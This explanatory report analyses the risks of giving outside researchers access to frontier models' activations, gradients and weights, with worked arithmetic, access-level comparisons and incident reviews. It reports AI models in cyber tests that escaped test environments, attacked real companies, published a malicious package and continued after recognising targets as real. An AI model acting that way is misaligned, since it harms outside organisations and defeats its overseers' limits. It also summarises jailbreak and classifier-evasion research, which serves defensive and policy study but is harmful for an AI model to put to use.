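# Security and misuse risks of giving outside researchers access to the internals of frontier AI models

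## What does internal access to a closed model mean?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their most capable language models on their own servers. Customers send text through a website or a programming interface (an API) and get text back, but they don't get the weights, the learned numbers that together with the architecture make up the model. A model offered this way is called closed. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 2.

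Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. To study a closed model, they need to see those computations, and often to interfere with them, as well as read its text. Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, sometimes want the same access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who see only outputs will miss some failures, including backdoors, which are behaviours that stay dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input.

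Developers hesitate to give outsiders this access, mostly for security reasons. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists leaks of intellectual property, reverse engineering and tampering among the companies' worries. The paper was written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, and supported by Google. How serious those worries are depends on which internal numbers a person gets, what they can do with them, and whose computer they work on.

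### From text to logits

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the example of "computation", which may become "com", "put" and "ation". The model looks up each token's embedding, which is a list of numbers, and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers.

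Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer has two steps. An attention step updates the list of numbers for each position in the text with information from other positions, so the list for "bank" can reflect a "river" a few words earlier. Then a small neural network transforms the list at each position separately. Both steps add their results to a running list called the residual stream. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations, or hidden states, and they change with the input. The weights, which determine how each step transforms its numbers, stay the same until someone trains the model further.

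After the last layer the model converts the final list into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = e^(its logit) ÷ (the sum of e^(logit) over all tokens)

If only three tokens were possible, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A sampling rule then picks one token, and the model adds it to the text and repeats the computation to produce the next one. An ordinary user sees only the picked tokens, not the computation that produced them.

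### A network small enough to work out by hand

For example, a network could have two inputs, x1 and x2, one hidden unit h and one output y. The weights from x1 and x2 to h are 3 and −1, and the weight from h to y is 2. The hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and replaces any negative total with zero.

h = max(0, 3·x1 − 1·x2)

y = 2·h

With inputs of 2 and 1, the hidden unit's value, called its activation, is 6 − 1 = 5, and the output is 10. With inputs of 1 and 1, the activation is 2 and the output is 4, but the three weights are the same.

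A gradient is a list of numbers that measure how much an output would change if each input, activation or weight changed slightly. At inputs of 2 and 1, the gradient with respect to the inputs is 6 for x1 (2 × 3) and −2 for x2. For example, raising x1 from 2 to 2.1 raises the hidden unit to 5.3 and the output to 10.6, a gain six times the change in x1. The gradient with respect to the weights is 4 and 2 for the two weights into the hidden unit, and 5 for the weight out of it. Input gradients show how to change the input to move the output, while weight gradients show how to change the model itself. Training consists of following the weight gradients in many small steps.

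Words can't be changed by small amounts, so a language model's input gradient usually refers to the gradient with respect to the embeddings. The output might be the logit of one particular token.

### What a researcher does with each kind of access

Someone who can read activations sees the 5 in the toy network. Interpretability researchers collect activations over many inputs and use them to train probes, which are small classifiers meant to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true, from the activations alone. Bucknall and Trager point out that a service could train a probe for researchers without showing them the raw values.

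Reading features is a narrower form of access. A feature is a direction or component in the activations that researchers associate with a recognisable concept, such as honesty. A service might return only the names and strengths of the active features. A researcher could use these to see which concepts were active when the model produced a suspicious answer, but would have to trust whoever labelled the features.

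A researcher can use gradients with respect to inputs to estimate which words in a prompt most influenced the answer, or to search for inputs that make the model fail. Gradients with respect to weights help locate the parts of the model that a behaviour depends on.

Steering means changing activations while the model runs. Setting the toy network's hidden unit to 0 makes the output 0 whatever the inputs, though no weight has changed. Researchers use such interventions to test causes. They may silence a component (ablation) or copy activations from one run into another. If the behaviour changes, they have evidence that the component contributed to it, whereas a probe can show only a correlation. Bucknall and Trager note that ablation does not require seeing the original value, so a developer could in principle grant write access without read access.

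Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on chosen examples. A researcher might use it to find out whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. Fine-tuning can also run through a service, where the researcher supplies the examples without seeing the weights.

Holding the weights includes every other kind of access, since a person with the weights and enough computing power can compute any activation or gradient and make any change to the model. Researchers value the freedom to run their own code as much as access to the model's internal values. One of the twelve people Bucknall and Trager interviewed said of interpretability that "at least at our current level of understanding, you'd need everything". In their review of published safety research, 14 of 25 interpretability papers studied models belonging to the researchers' own organisation, 9 studied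 open models, 2 used a mixture, and none relied on an API alone. The sample dates from April 2023 and shows what researchers used, which may be more than they needed.

### Access levels, and an argument over grey

Casper and colleagues define black-box access as sending inputs and seeing outputs, grey-box access as limited access to a model's inner workings, and white-box access as full access, including the weights. They add a category that is important for closed models, "de facto white-box" access, which lets a person run any process on the model but not copy its weights. They class this as a very light form of grey-box access.

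Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) define three access levels for outside evaluators in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information about the model, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. They wanted to clarify what counts as "appropriate" access, which the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for but doesn't specify.

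Hurel and colleagues borrow these levels and add a distinction between read access, which means seeing activations, weights and architecture, and write access, which means changing activations, weights or safety controls. They rate write access as the riskiest kind. The RUSI levels sort several items differently from the earlier ones.

| What the outsider gets | Charnock and colleagues | Hurel and colleagues |
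|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before its answer) | AL1 | AL2 |
| System prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text) | AL1 | AL2 |
| Log-probabilities (logarithms of the token probabilities) | AL2 | AL2 |
| Logits | AL3 | AL2 |
| Some activations, to read | AL3 | AL2 |
| Fine-tuning on the outsider's own data | AL2 | AL2 |
| Gradients | AL3 | AL3 |
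| Steering | AL3 | AL3 |
| The weights themselves | not listed | AL3 |

Charnock and colleagues are inconsistent about logits and activations. They describe both as grey-box when they define their categories, but omit them from the list for AL2 and add them at AL3. It is therefore unclear whether a developer who promises AL2 access is promising activations, which most interpretability work requires.

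Definitions also differ at the top of the scale. Casper and colleagues include copying the weights in white-box access, while a service that never releases the weights can satisfy Charnock and colleagues' AL3 list. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, counts source code and the training procedure as part of white-box access, but Casper and colleagues put them in a separate category. A list of the signals an access arrangement provides is therefore a better guide to its risk than a label such as "white-box".

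### Sending out, hosting, or bringing the researcher in

A developer can give a researcher the same internal data in three ways. It can send the weights, so that the researcher runs the model on their own machines. It can host the model behind a service that returns the permitted data on request. Or it can bring the researcher on site to work on the company's machines under its supervision.

Sending out a model's weights is nearly irreversible. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) divides access into seven levels, from fully closed to fully open, with downloads starting at the fifth. From that level on, the developer can lose control over how people fine-tune and use the model, even if it screened applicants. A common example is Meta's LLaMA, whose weights leaked online a week after the company began taking requests from researchers.

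A developer that hosts the model can log each request, limit the number of requests and cut off a user. On-site work adds physical controls. Charnock and colleagues mention document rooms, escorts and personnel screening, all routine in other industries.

The toy network shows why delivery matters so much. Suppose an outsider knows the form of the network but not its weights, and may read the hidden unit. Inputs of 2 and 1 give a reading of 5, and inputs of 1 and 1 give a reading of 2. Calling the unknown weights a and b, the outsider has two equations:

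2a + b = 5

a + b = 2

The solution is a = 3 and b = −1, so two readings are enough to determine both weights into the unit. A single reading would have left the weights undetermined, and so would any number of readings reported only as "high" or "low". A frontier model has many layers and vastly more weights, so this arithmetic does not carry over directly, but the number and precision of the readings still matter. "Access to activations" could mean raw numbers for unlimited inputs of the outsider's choosing, or a probe's verdict on a few hundred approved inputs, and these are very different levels of access.

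Similarly, a person who holds the weights can steer the model in private for as long as they like, with no filter checking the outputs. On a hosted service, the developer can keep its filters running, see which changes the person requests, and end the session.

Some risks remain however access is provided, because researchers remember what they learn. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A researcher interviewed by Bucknall and Trager doubted that a service could support interpretability work without revealing the number and sizes of the model's components. On-site supervision might not help with this, since a few such figures are easy to remember.

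### Marginal uplift

Whether any of this is dangerous also depends on what the person could do already. Marginal uplift is what a form of access adds to what the same person could already do without it:

marginal uplift = what the person can do with the access − the most the same person can do without it

The idea of marginal risk comes from the debate over open models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) defines an open model's marginal risk as the extent to which it increases intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. For internal access to a closed model, the baseline includes open-weight models and ordinary use of the closed model itself. Its customers can already try jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse.

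Uplift depends on what an attacker could already do without internal access. Suppose steering gets a model to answer 95 of 100 harmful requests. If ordinary jailbreaks already succeed on 90, the uplift is 5 requests in 100, and if they succeed on 10, it is 85. The uplift also varies with the attacker's aim. Someone who wants to practise gradient-based attacks can get nearly everything from an open-weight model, but an open model is no substitute for someone who wants to steal the closed model's weights, so the baseline for theft is much lower.

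Measured baselines are scarce. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations of open-weight models still do not compare them systematically with the alternatives. The baseline also changes as stronger open-weight models let outsiders do more without help from a closed developer. As closed models get stronger, access to their internals might also become more useful, so an estimate of uplift has to be tied to specific models and a date.

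## Who could misuse the access, and what has gone wrong so far?

The danger of internal access also depends on who ends up using it. Developers have four cases to consider.

- **A hostile researcher** applies for access in order to misuse it. They might work for a foreign government or a competing company, and want to copy the model or find ways around its refusals.
- **A compromised researcher** is honest, but an attacker has stolen their password or taken over their laptop. The developer's server then receives harmful requests from an approved account.
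- **A careless researcher** is also honest. They might save a model's activations in a folder that anyone can open, or leave an access key in code they share.
- **A rival company** needs no account at all. It reads the researcher's published paper and learns something the developer would have kept private, such as the size of a layer. The researcher may have kept to the agreement throughout.

Vetting means checking an applicant's identity, purpose and security before granting access. Checks on identity and purpose can stop a hostile researcher, though they may miss one with a clean record, or one whom a government recruits later. They don't stop an attacker who steals an approved researcher's password. Security checks make theft and careless mistakes less likely but can't rule them out. Vetting also can't stop a rival from reading a published paper. To guard against that, the developer would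 have to review papers before publication.

In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, a paper on testing models remotely, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) describe similar threats from insiders, cyberattacks and weaknesses in the evaluation process. They suggest classifying attackers by capacity and intent. In the RUSI paper, Hurel and colleagues separate deliberate exploitation from unintentional compromise and add model misbehaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. They concentrate mostly on people rather than model misbehaviour, but the most publicised incidents of 2026 involved models that attacked real companies during tests.

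### RUSI's risk categories and ratings

Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks and illustrate each with a real event.

| Risk | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone obtains a working copy of the model, by taking the weights or by distillation (training another model to imitate it) | OpenAI's claim in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled its models through the API |
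| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training process to build a similar model | US charges that a former Google employee stole details of its AI supercomputing centres |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model itself, for example by planting a backdoor | WormGPT, a tool for criminals built on the open-weight model GPT-J 6B |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets past the safeguards without changing the model | EchoLeak, a flaw through which hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak private data |
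| Accidental exposure | An error or weak protection reveals sensitive material | The leak of Meta's LLaMA |
| Credential compromise | An attacker uses an approved outsider's login | The theft of access tokens from Drift, a chatbot that companies connect to their customer records |
| Access persistence | An outsider's access continues after the approved period | A folder of guidance for training Anthropic's models, which a contractor left open to the public |

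They treat an eighth item, weaponisation, as a possible outcome of the others. It means using the model's abilities to do real-world harm.

Of the seven examples, only the LLaMA leak began with access that a developer had granted to outside researchers. The authors acknowledge that their examples aren't specific to third-party testing. Some are also only loosely relevant. For instance, the contractor's folder was open because of a configuration error, and the authors cite no evidence that anyone misused it.

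Their Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each risk. These are the ratings for ordinary queries and for access to internals:

| Risk | Sending queries | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | Not applicable |
| Model manipulation | Not applicable | Not applicable | High |
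| Jailbreak or safety bypass | High | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Medium | Not applicable | High |

A "high" rating means the access is a primary mechanism for the threat, and the attack would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access helps, and "low" means it contributes indirectly or slightly. The ratings don't estimate how often an attack will happen or how much damage it would do.

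The ratings don't measure marginal uplift either. Sending queries is rated high for jailbreaks, and reading internals only medium. Any customer of a closed model can send queries, so the high rating describes a risk the developer already accepts when it sells the service.

RUSI rates the risk of theft through read access as high, mainly because its definition of read access includes the weights, which someone could copy directly. A hosted service that returns activations but never the weights prevents this direct copying. The matrix doesn't separately rate the risk that an outsider works out weights from activations, as in the toy network.

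The ratings came from three online workshops between October and December 2025 and from consultations with individual experts. The 39 participants included evaluators, cybersecurity specialists, policy experts and AI company staff. Taskforce members and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026. Google, which supported the project, has a commercial interest in how people judge these risks, although the authors conclude that the risks don't justify a blanket restriction on access. They describe the ratings as "indicative rather than conclusive".

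The evidence behind the ratings is uneven, and the paper describes some of the threats as hypothetical. The ratings for changing internals have the best experimental support. For manipulation, the paper cites work on backdoors and poisoned training data. For safety bypass, it cites an experiment in which fine-tuning undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model. These experiments show that people who can retrain a model can make it unsafe, but not what a researcher could do by steering activations through a monitored service.

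Support for the read-access ratings is more indirect. For theft, the paper cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, on how attackers might steal weights. For jailbreaks, it cites Casper and colleagues, whose main argument is that auditors need more access. It cites nothing in the matrix for accidental exposure, though the LLaMA leak is a real case.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta gave LLaMA to outside researchers it had approved. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on BitTorrent, a network where users download files from one another. Meta could not recall those copies.

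Hurel and colleagues blame the leak of Meta's model on human and technical errors and inadequate protections, drawing on a June 2023 letter from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They classify the leak as accidental exposure, which is accurate in that Meta didn't mean to publish the model. But someone with a copy must have posted it, and they don't say who. It could have been an approved researcher who wanted the model to be public, or someone who got the file from a careless or hacked researcher.

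Internal access clearly contributed to the leak, because the recipients held the weights, whereas with a hosted model they would have had no file to post. The leak is therefore strong evidence about the risk of sending weights to many people, but much weaker evidence about the risk of a service that returns activations for a limited set of inputs.

### Models that attacked real companies during tests

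The best-documented incidents of 2026 came from cybersecurity testing. Before releasing a model, developers hire outside firms to test how well it can hack. A common test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a fictional network and retrieve hidden information. Developers switch off some of the model's usual safeguards for these tests to measure what it can do without them.

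On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The runs involved test environments belonging to Irregular, an outside security firm. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

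The six runs formed three incidents:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose domain name matched that of the fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In all four its written reasoning eventually identified the system as real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of code written in the Python language. In the hour or so before PyPI removed it, 15 real systems downloaded and ran the package. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further into its systems.
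- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Later checks found a fourth incident. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had reached outside systems in January, which Anthropic did not discover until August. In its September assessment, Anthropic said that all four incidents had happened in tests built by the same partner.

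Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from OpenAI and Meta had also compromised outside organisations while Irregular was testing them. According to the trade publication ComplexDiscovery, Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had exploited a weakness at an unnamed company, but did not confirm a press claim that the model had altered that company's internal systems.

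Google had been one of the few AI labs that had not disclosed a security lapse, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a test in May (*Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*, Xinhua, 2026). In one run the model guessed passwords, and in two others it found login details in public code repositories. Google said the model stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies, and that it caused no damage.

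According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the firm's engineers chose a company name they believed was fictional, but it matched a real domain. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, which made them hard to spot among logs already full of simulated attacks. It also says all the later disclosures trace back to a single test scenario, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's description of three different scenarios.

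As far as the public accounts show, none of these incidents involved access to model internals. The models received text instructions and used software tools, and no account describes testers reading activations, computing gradients or steering. Irregular also says it has no evidence that its customers' systems were breached or their data leaked, so the incidents are not known to have exposed any developer's weights.

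These were mistakes by honest people at a firm that the largest AI companies had chosen to trust. Vetting evidently did not prevent them, but Anthropic says that checking the internet connections before the tests and watching the logs in real time could have. The mistakes were dangerous because they let an AI agent with hacking instructions and reduced safeguards reach the open internet. A researcher who records activations while a model reads a fixed set of sentences doesn't need hacking instructions, reduced safeguards or internet access. The incidents are more directly relevant to researchers who want to steer a model while it operates software tools.

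Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test. The model took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic does not mention access to internals in this case either.

### Unauthorised access through a contractor

The case closest to a compromised researcher involves Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the model, which it considered too dangerous for general release, to a limited group of companies so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced the plan.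 Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documents it had seen.

According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one member of the group that gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed where Anthropic had put the model, based on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training company. The stolen information included the naming formats of earlier models, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*.

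Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access to its Mythos model through a vendor's systems. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reported that the company had so far found no compromise of its own systems. The outcome of the investigation is not public.

Someone with legitimate access to one part of a company's systems used it to reach another part. The contractor's worker had their own login, and the reports don't describe a stolen account. The group reportedly used Mythos as ordinary users would, for simple tasks such as building websites, and the reports don't mention activations, gradients or weights. If the service had also offered activations, the group could presumably have read those too.

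David Lindner, the chief information security officer at the software security company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was almost inevitable, because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. The arithmetic supports his general point. Suppose each person with access has a 1% chance per year of losing control of their account, independently of the others. With 50 people, the chance that at least one account is lost within a year is

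1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39

or about 39%. With 10 people it is a little under 10%. The 1% is only an illustration, but a large programme has to expect some compromised accounts even if every participant is honest. Lindner went further and said that China must already have Mythos, which was an inference from the forum leak and not a report of a known theft.

Login theft at outside suppliers is already common enough to be a practical concern. In August 2025, attackers stole the tokens that the Drift chatbot used to connect to companies' Salesforce accounts, which hold customer records. They took large volumes of data and searched it for more passwords and access keys. One supplier's stolen tokens therefore exposed many of its customers. A theft from one research group could similarly expose several AI developers if they had all given the group access and it kept all its keys on one server.

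Hurel and colleagues rate credential compromise as medium for sending queries, reading internals and changing internals alike. That makes sense, since a thief steals a password in the same way whatever it unlocks. But what the thief can do next depends on the access behind the account, so that access matters as much as the account's security. Hurel and colleagues recommend logins that expire automatically, among other controls.

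### No known abuse of activations or gradients

None of the incidents above involved a vetted researcher abusing access to activations or gradients. Hurel and colleagues give no example of such abuse, and no public case is known.

The lack of a case is weak evidence of safety, because few outsiders have had this kind of access. In 2025 Tlaie and Farrell still described most outside assessments as black-box, and deeper access is only beginning. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic has named the consulting firm Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator", with access comparable to an employee's.

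A short calculation shows how little a clean record proves when the numbers are small. Let p be the chance that a researcher abuses the access, and assume that researchers act independently. The chance of no abuse among n researchers is (1 − p)^n. The highest value of p that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 researchers, this gives about 9.5%, so a clean record among 30 people is compatible with nearly one in ten being willing to abuse the access. For 300, the figure falls to about 1%. Nobody has published the real number of people with this access, so 30 and 300 are only examples.

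The calculation also assumes that the developer detects every abuse and makes it public. If it detected and reported only half of the cases, the limit for 30 researchers would double to about 19%. Detection can be slow even when developers keep detailed records. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident, and the two affected organisations it had reached by its July report had not noticed the intrusions themselves. Hurel and colleagues say that developers disclose few incidents and have no comprehensive framework for reporting them.

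Developers probably gave access first to people they already knew and trusted, who are less likely to abuse it than a larger pool of applicants would be. But the criminal charges against the former Google employee suggest that even hiring someone doesn't remove the risk of theft. If a developer gave several hundred outside researchers access to activations, logged their requests and published any abuse it found, a clean record would be much more informative than the record so far.

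## How much does gradient access help someone find jailbreaks?

Nobody is known to have misused gradients from a closed model, so estimates of the danger must come from experiments. The main worry is that a researcher who can compute gradients could find jailbreaks that ordinary customers would miss, or find them much faster. *Jailbroken* (2023), an early study of why safety training fails, concluded that existing methods did not withstand users trying to break them. It left open whether white-box access would produce stronger attacks. Later experiments partly answer that question, and the results differ for text, images and the separate filters that developers now put around their models.

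### How a gradient guides a search

An automated jailbreak search repeatedly changes an input and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to complying. In the toy network from earlier, the gradient at inputs of 2 and 1 was 6 for x1 and −2 for x2, so a searcher who wants a higher output should raise x1 and lower x2. Someone who sees the exact output but no gradient needs three queries to learn the same slopes, one to get the starting output of 10 and one after nudging each input separately.

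The saving is trivial with two inputs, but a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. One gradient calculation takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs of the model and gives the slope for every number. Testing the numbers one at a time would take 150,529 queries. Other methods can estimate a gradient from a model's scores with fewer queries, but Casper and colleagues describe them as inefficient substitutes for the gradient itself.

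Someone who sees only the final outcome learns even less. Suppose the toy service reported only whether the output had passed 12. All three queries would return "no", and the searcher wouldn't know which change had helped. Customers of a closed model are often in this position, because they see whether the model refused or answered, but not how close it came to doing the other.

### Why the advantage shrinks for text

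A gradient is accurate only for small changes, such as making a pixel slightly brighter, and replacing one token with another is usually a large change. In the toy network, suppose x2 could only be 1 or 8. The gradient of −2 predicts that moving from 1 to 8 will lower the output by 14, from 10 to −4. The real output is 0, because the hidden unit can't go below zero.

The gradient is still useful for text as a rough guide. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are about two million ways to replace one token in a 20-token passage. A single gradient calculation estimates the effect of every replacement, but many of the estimates are wrong, so the searcher still has to run the model to see which replacements work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for a widely used gradient-guided method that imply 256,000 runs of the model to produce one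 short string.

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, call current gradient-based attacks on text "still unreliable". They generally recommend methods that work on the text directly, such as automated trial and error or prompts written by people. Casper and colleagues, who favour giving auditors more access, accept that some methods that only query the model are competitive with gradient-based attacks on language models. They say gradient-based attacks dominate research on image recognition, where the inputs are continuous.

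### Borrowing another model's gradients

An attacker without access to a closed model's gradients can compute gradients on an open-weight model and hope that the resulting jailbreak also works on the closed one. Researchers call this transfer. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) showed that transfer could work for text. The experiment used gradients from a few open models to build strings meant to work on many harmful requests at once, then tested them on 388 requests. The strings succeeded almost every time on several open models that were not used to build them, but much less often on others, such as ChatGLM-6B. They also worked to varying degrees on closed models, and Claude 2 was the most resistant of the commercial systems tested.

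Those models are now several generations old, so the success rates are weak evidence about current ones. But the experiment shows that outsiders could already make use of gradients before any developer gave them access to a closed model's gradients. That access therefore helps them only to the extent that the closed model's own gradients work better than those from other models.

Gradients from one model seem to be less useful for jailbreaking another with images than with text. Many current models accept images, and an attacker can adjust an image's pixels to push the model towards complying with a request. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that, despite considerable effort, images built to jailbreak one model rarely worked on another. Transfer partly succeeded between models that started from identical weights and were then trained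 somewhat differently, but failed when the number of training stages differed.

This suggests that an attacker needs a model closely related to the target, which outsiders rarely have when the target is closed. An attacker with gradients from the target itself wouldn't need a related model, so gradient access could help more with image jailbreaks than with text jailbreaks. The 2024 study didn't test how much more.

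Newer work makes the gap look smaller. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) reports an attack using altered images that transferred to closed models without access to their internals. On images the attack had not been tuned on, it succeeded 61.7% of the time against GPT-4o, compared with 38.0% for an earlier method, and 56.7% of the time against Gemini 2.0, compared with 36.8%. Success meant moving the model's answer towards a target the researchers had chosen, so these figures don't show that the same images would make a model answer a harmful request.

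### Using the target's own gradients

Nasr and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model reads. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

One defence added a protective instruction to the model's prompt. A gradient-based attack got past it 96% of the time. An attack based on reinforcement learning, in which a second model learns from feedback on its earlier attempts, succeeded 98% of the time without the target's gradients. A person with gradient access could use either method, so their best result would also be 98%, which is a marginal uplift of zero by the measure introduced earlier.

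That comparison covers only one defence, and both methods' success rates were so close to 100% that it couldn't have shown much difference between them. Nasr and colleagues also chose an attack to suit each defence instead of running every attack on all of them, and they assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power. Their results therefore don't show whether attackers with gradients would reach the same success rate sooner or with less computing power.

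Attackers often have good alternatives to gradient access. For two defences against prompt injection, a fixed set of known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search that needed no gradients succeeded more than 95% of the time. More than 500 people also took part in an online competition to break the defences. They produced 265 successful attacks on one and 178 on the other, and succeeded in every scenario they tried.

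Tests of commercial systems support the same conclusion. The UK AI Security Institute reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, in every system it has tested. The answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards. When the success rate is already that high, gradients can mainly save an attacker time and money or help them avoid detection.

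The institute's timings give a rough limit on how much time gradients can save. The institute compared two systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system with a publicly known method, but more than 7 hours to break the later one with a new method. If an expert can break a system in 7 hours without gradients, gradients can save that expert at most 7 hours. A novice would need far longer without them, but is also less likely to receive research access or know how to use it.

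The time needed to find a jailbreak varies widely. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reported that jailbreaking a model took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. In 2026 the institute took 6 hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that covered malicious cyber requests, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

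The summary of Davies's talk also says that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of gradients, because a person who holds the weights can also remove the model's refusals and run it without filters.

Gradient access could also help attackers more if jailbreaking without it keeps getting harder. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Davies attributes the improvement so far mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, including separate classifiers, and only weakly to models becoming more capable.

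### Separate classifiers

A classifier here is a model that sorts requests or answers into harmful and harmless. An input classifier checks what the user sends, and an output classifier checks what the main model writes. If either flags the exchange, the service can block it even if the main model would have complied. An attacker therefore has to get past both the main model's refusals and the classifiers.

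In well-defended systems, the classifiers are harder to get past than the main model's refusals. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) describes an automated attack on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and on OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. To get past the main models' refusals, the institute used a basic jailbreak found by a person, and it says such jailbreaks are much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers. People had previously spent more than 3,700 hours trying to break Anthropic's system, with only one fully successful attack.

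The only feedback the automated search received on each attempt was whether the classifier had blocked the input. The search still found jailbreaks that worked on harmful biological questions it had not used. The institute scored each answer by checking whether it contained specific technical details.

| Result | Constitutional Classifiers | GPT-5's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 25.5% | 75.6% |
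| Best score in 50 attempts per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |
| Average score with basic prompting added | 68% | not stated separately |
| Best score in 50 attempts with prompting | 80.4% | not stated separately |
| Queries used in the search | about 660,000 | about 800,000 |
| Cost | about $330 | about $210 |

Before the attack, the average score against Anthropic's classifiers was 0%. These results show that a determined team can beat strong classifiers without gradients or even a confidence score. But the low cost of the queries understates the effort, because the attack took months to develop. Even with the institute's help, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it. The institute also used accounts that OpenAI had exempted from bans.

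That exemption matters because a search this large attracts attention. Suppose a classifier flags one query in ten and the company closes an account after 20 flags. A search of 660,000 queries would then produce 66,000 flags and get 3,300 accounts closed. The real figures aren't public, but the institute recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests, since judging each request separately did not stop the attack.

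Gradients from the classifier could help an attacker by showing which changes lower the harm score. The search might then need far fewer blocked attempts, which would give the company fewer warnings. The institute says that most earlier automated attacks fail against such systems because they depend on richer information, including gradients and confidence scores. Keeping that information private therefore offers some protection, but the institute's own attack shows that this protection is limited.

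Gradients from the main model can show how each word affects its tendency to refuse, but they would not normally show how a separate classifier will score the passage, because the classifier has its own weights. A string found using only the main model's gradients might therefore work in a research session and then fail on the public service.

The separation is less complete for classifiers that read the main model's activations. OpenAI says it added activation classifiers against cyber misuse for GPT-5.6. The effect of a change in the input on such a classifier's score has two parts:

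change in score per change in input = (change in score per change in activations) × (change in activations per change in input)

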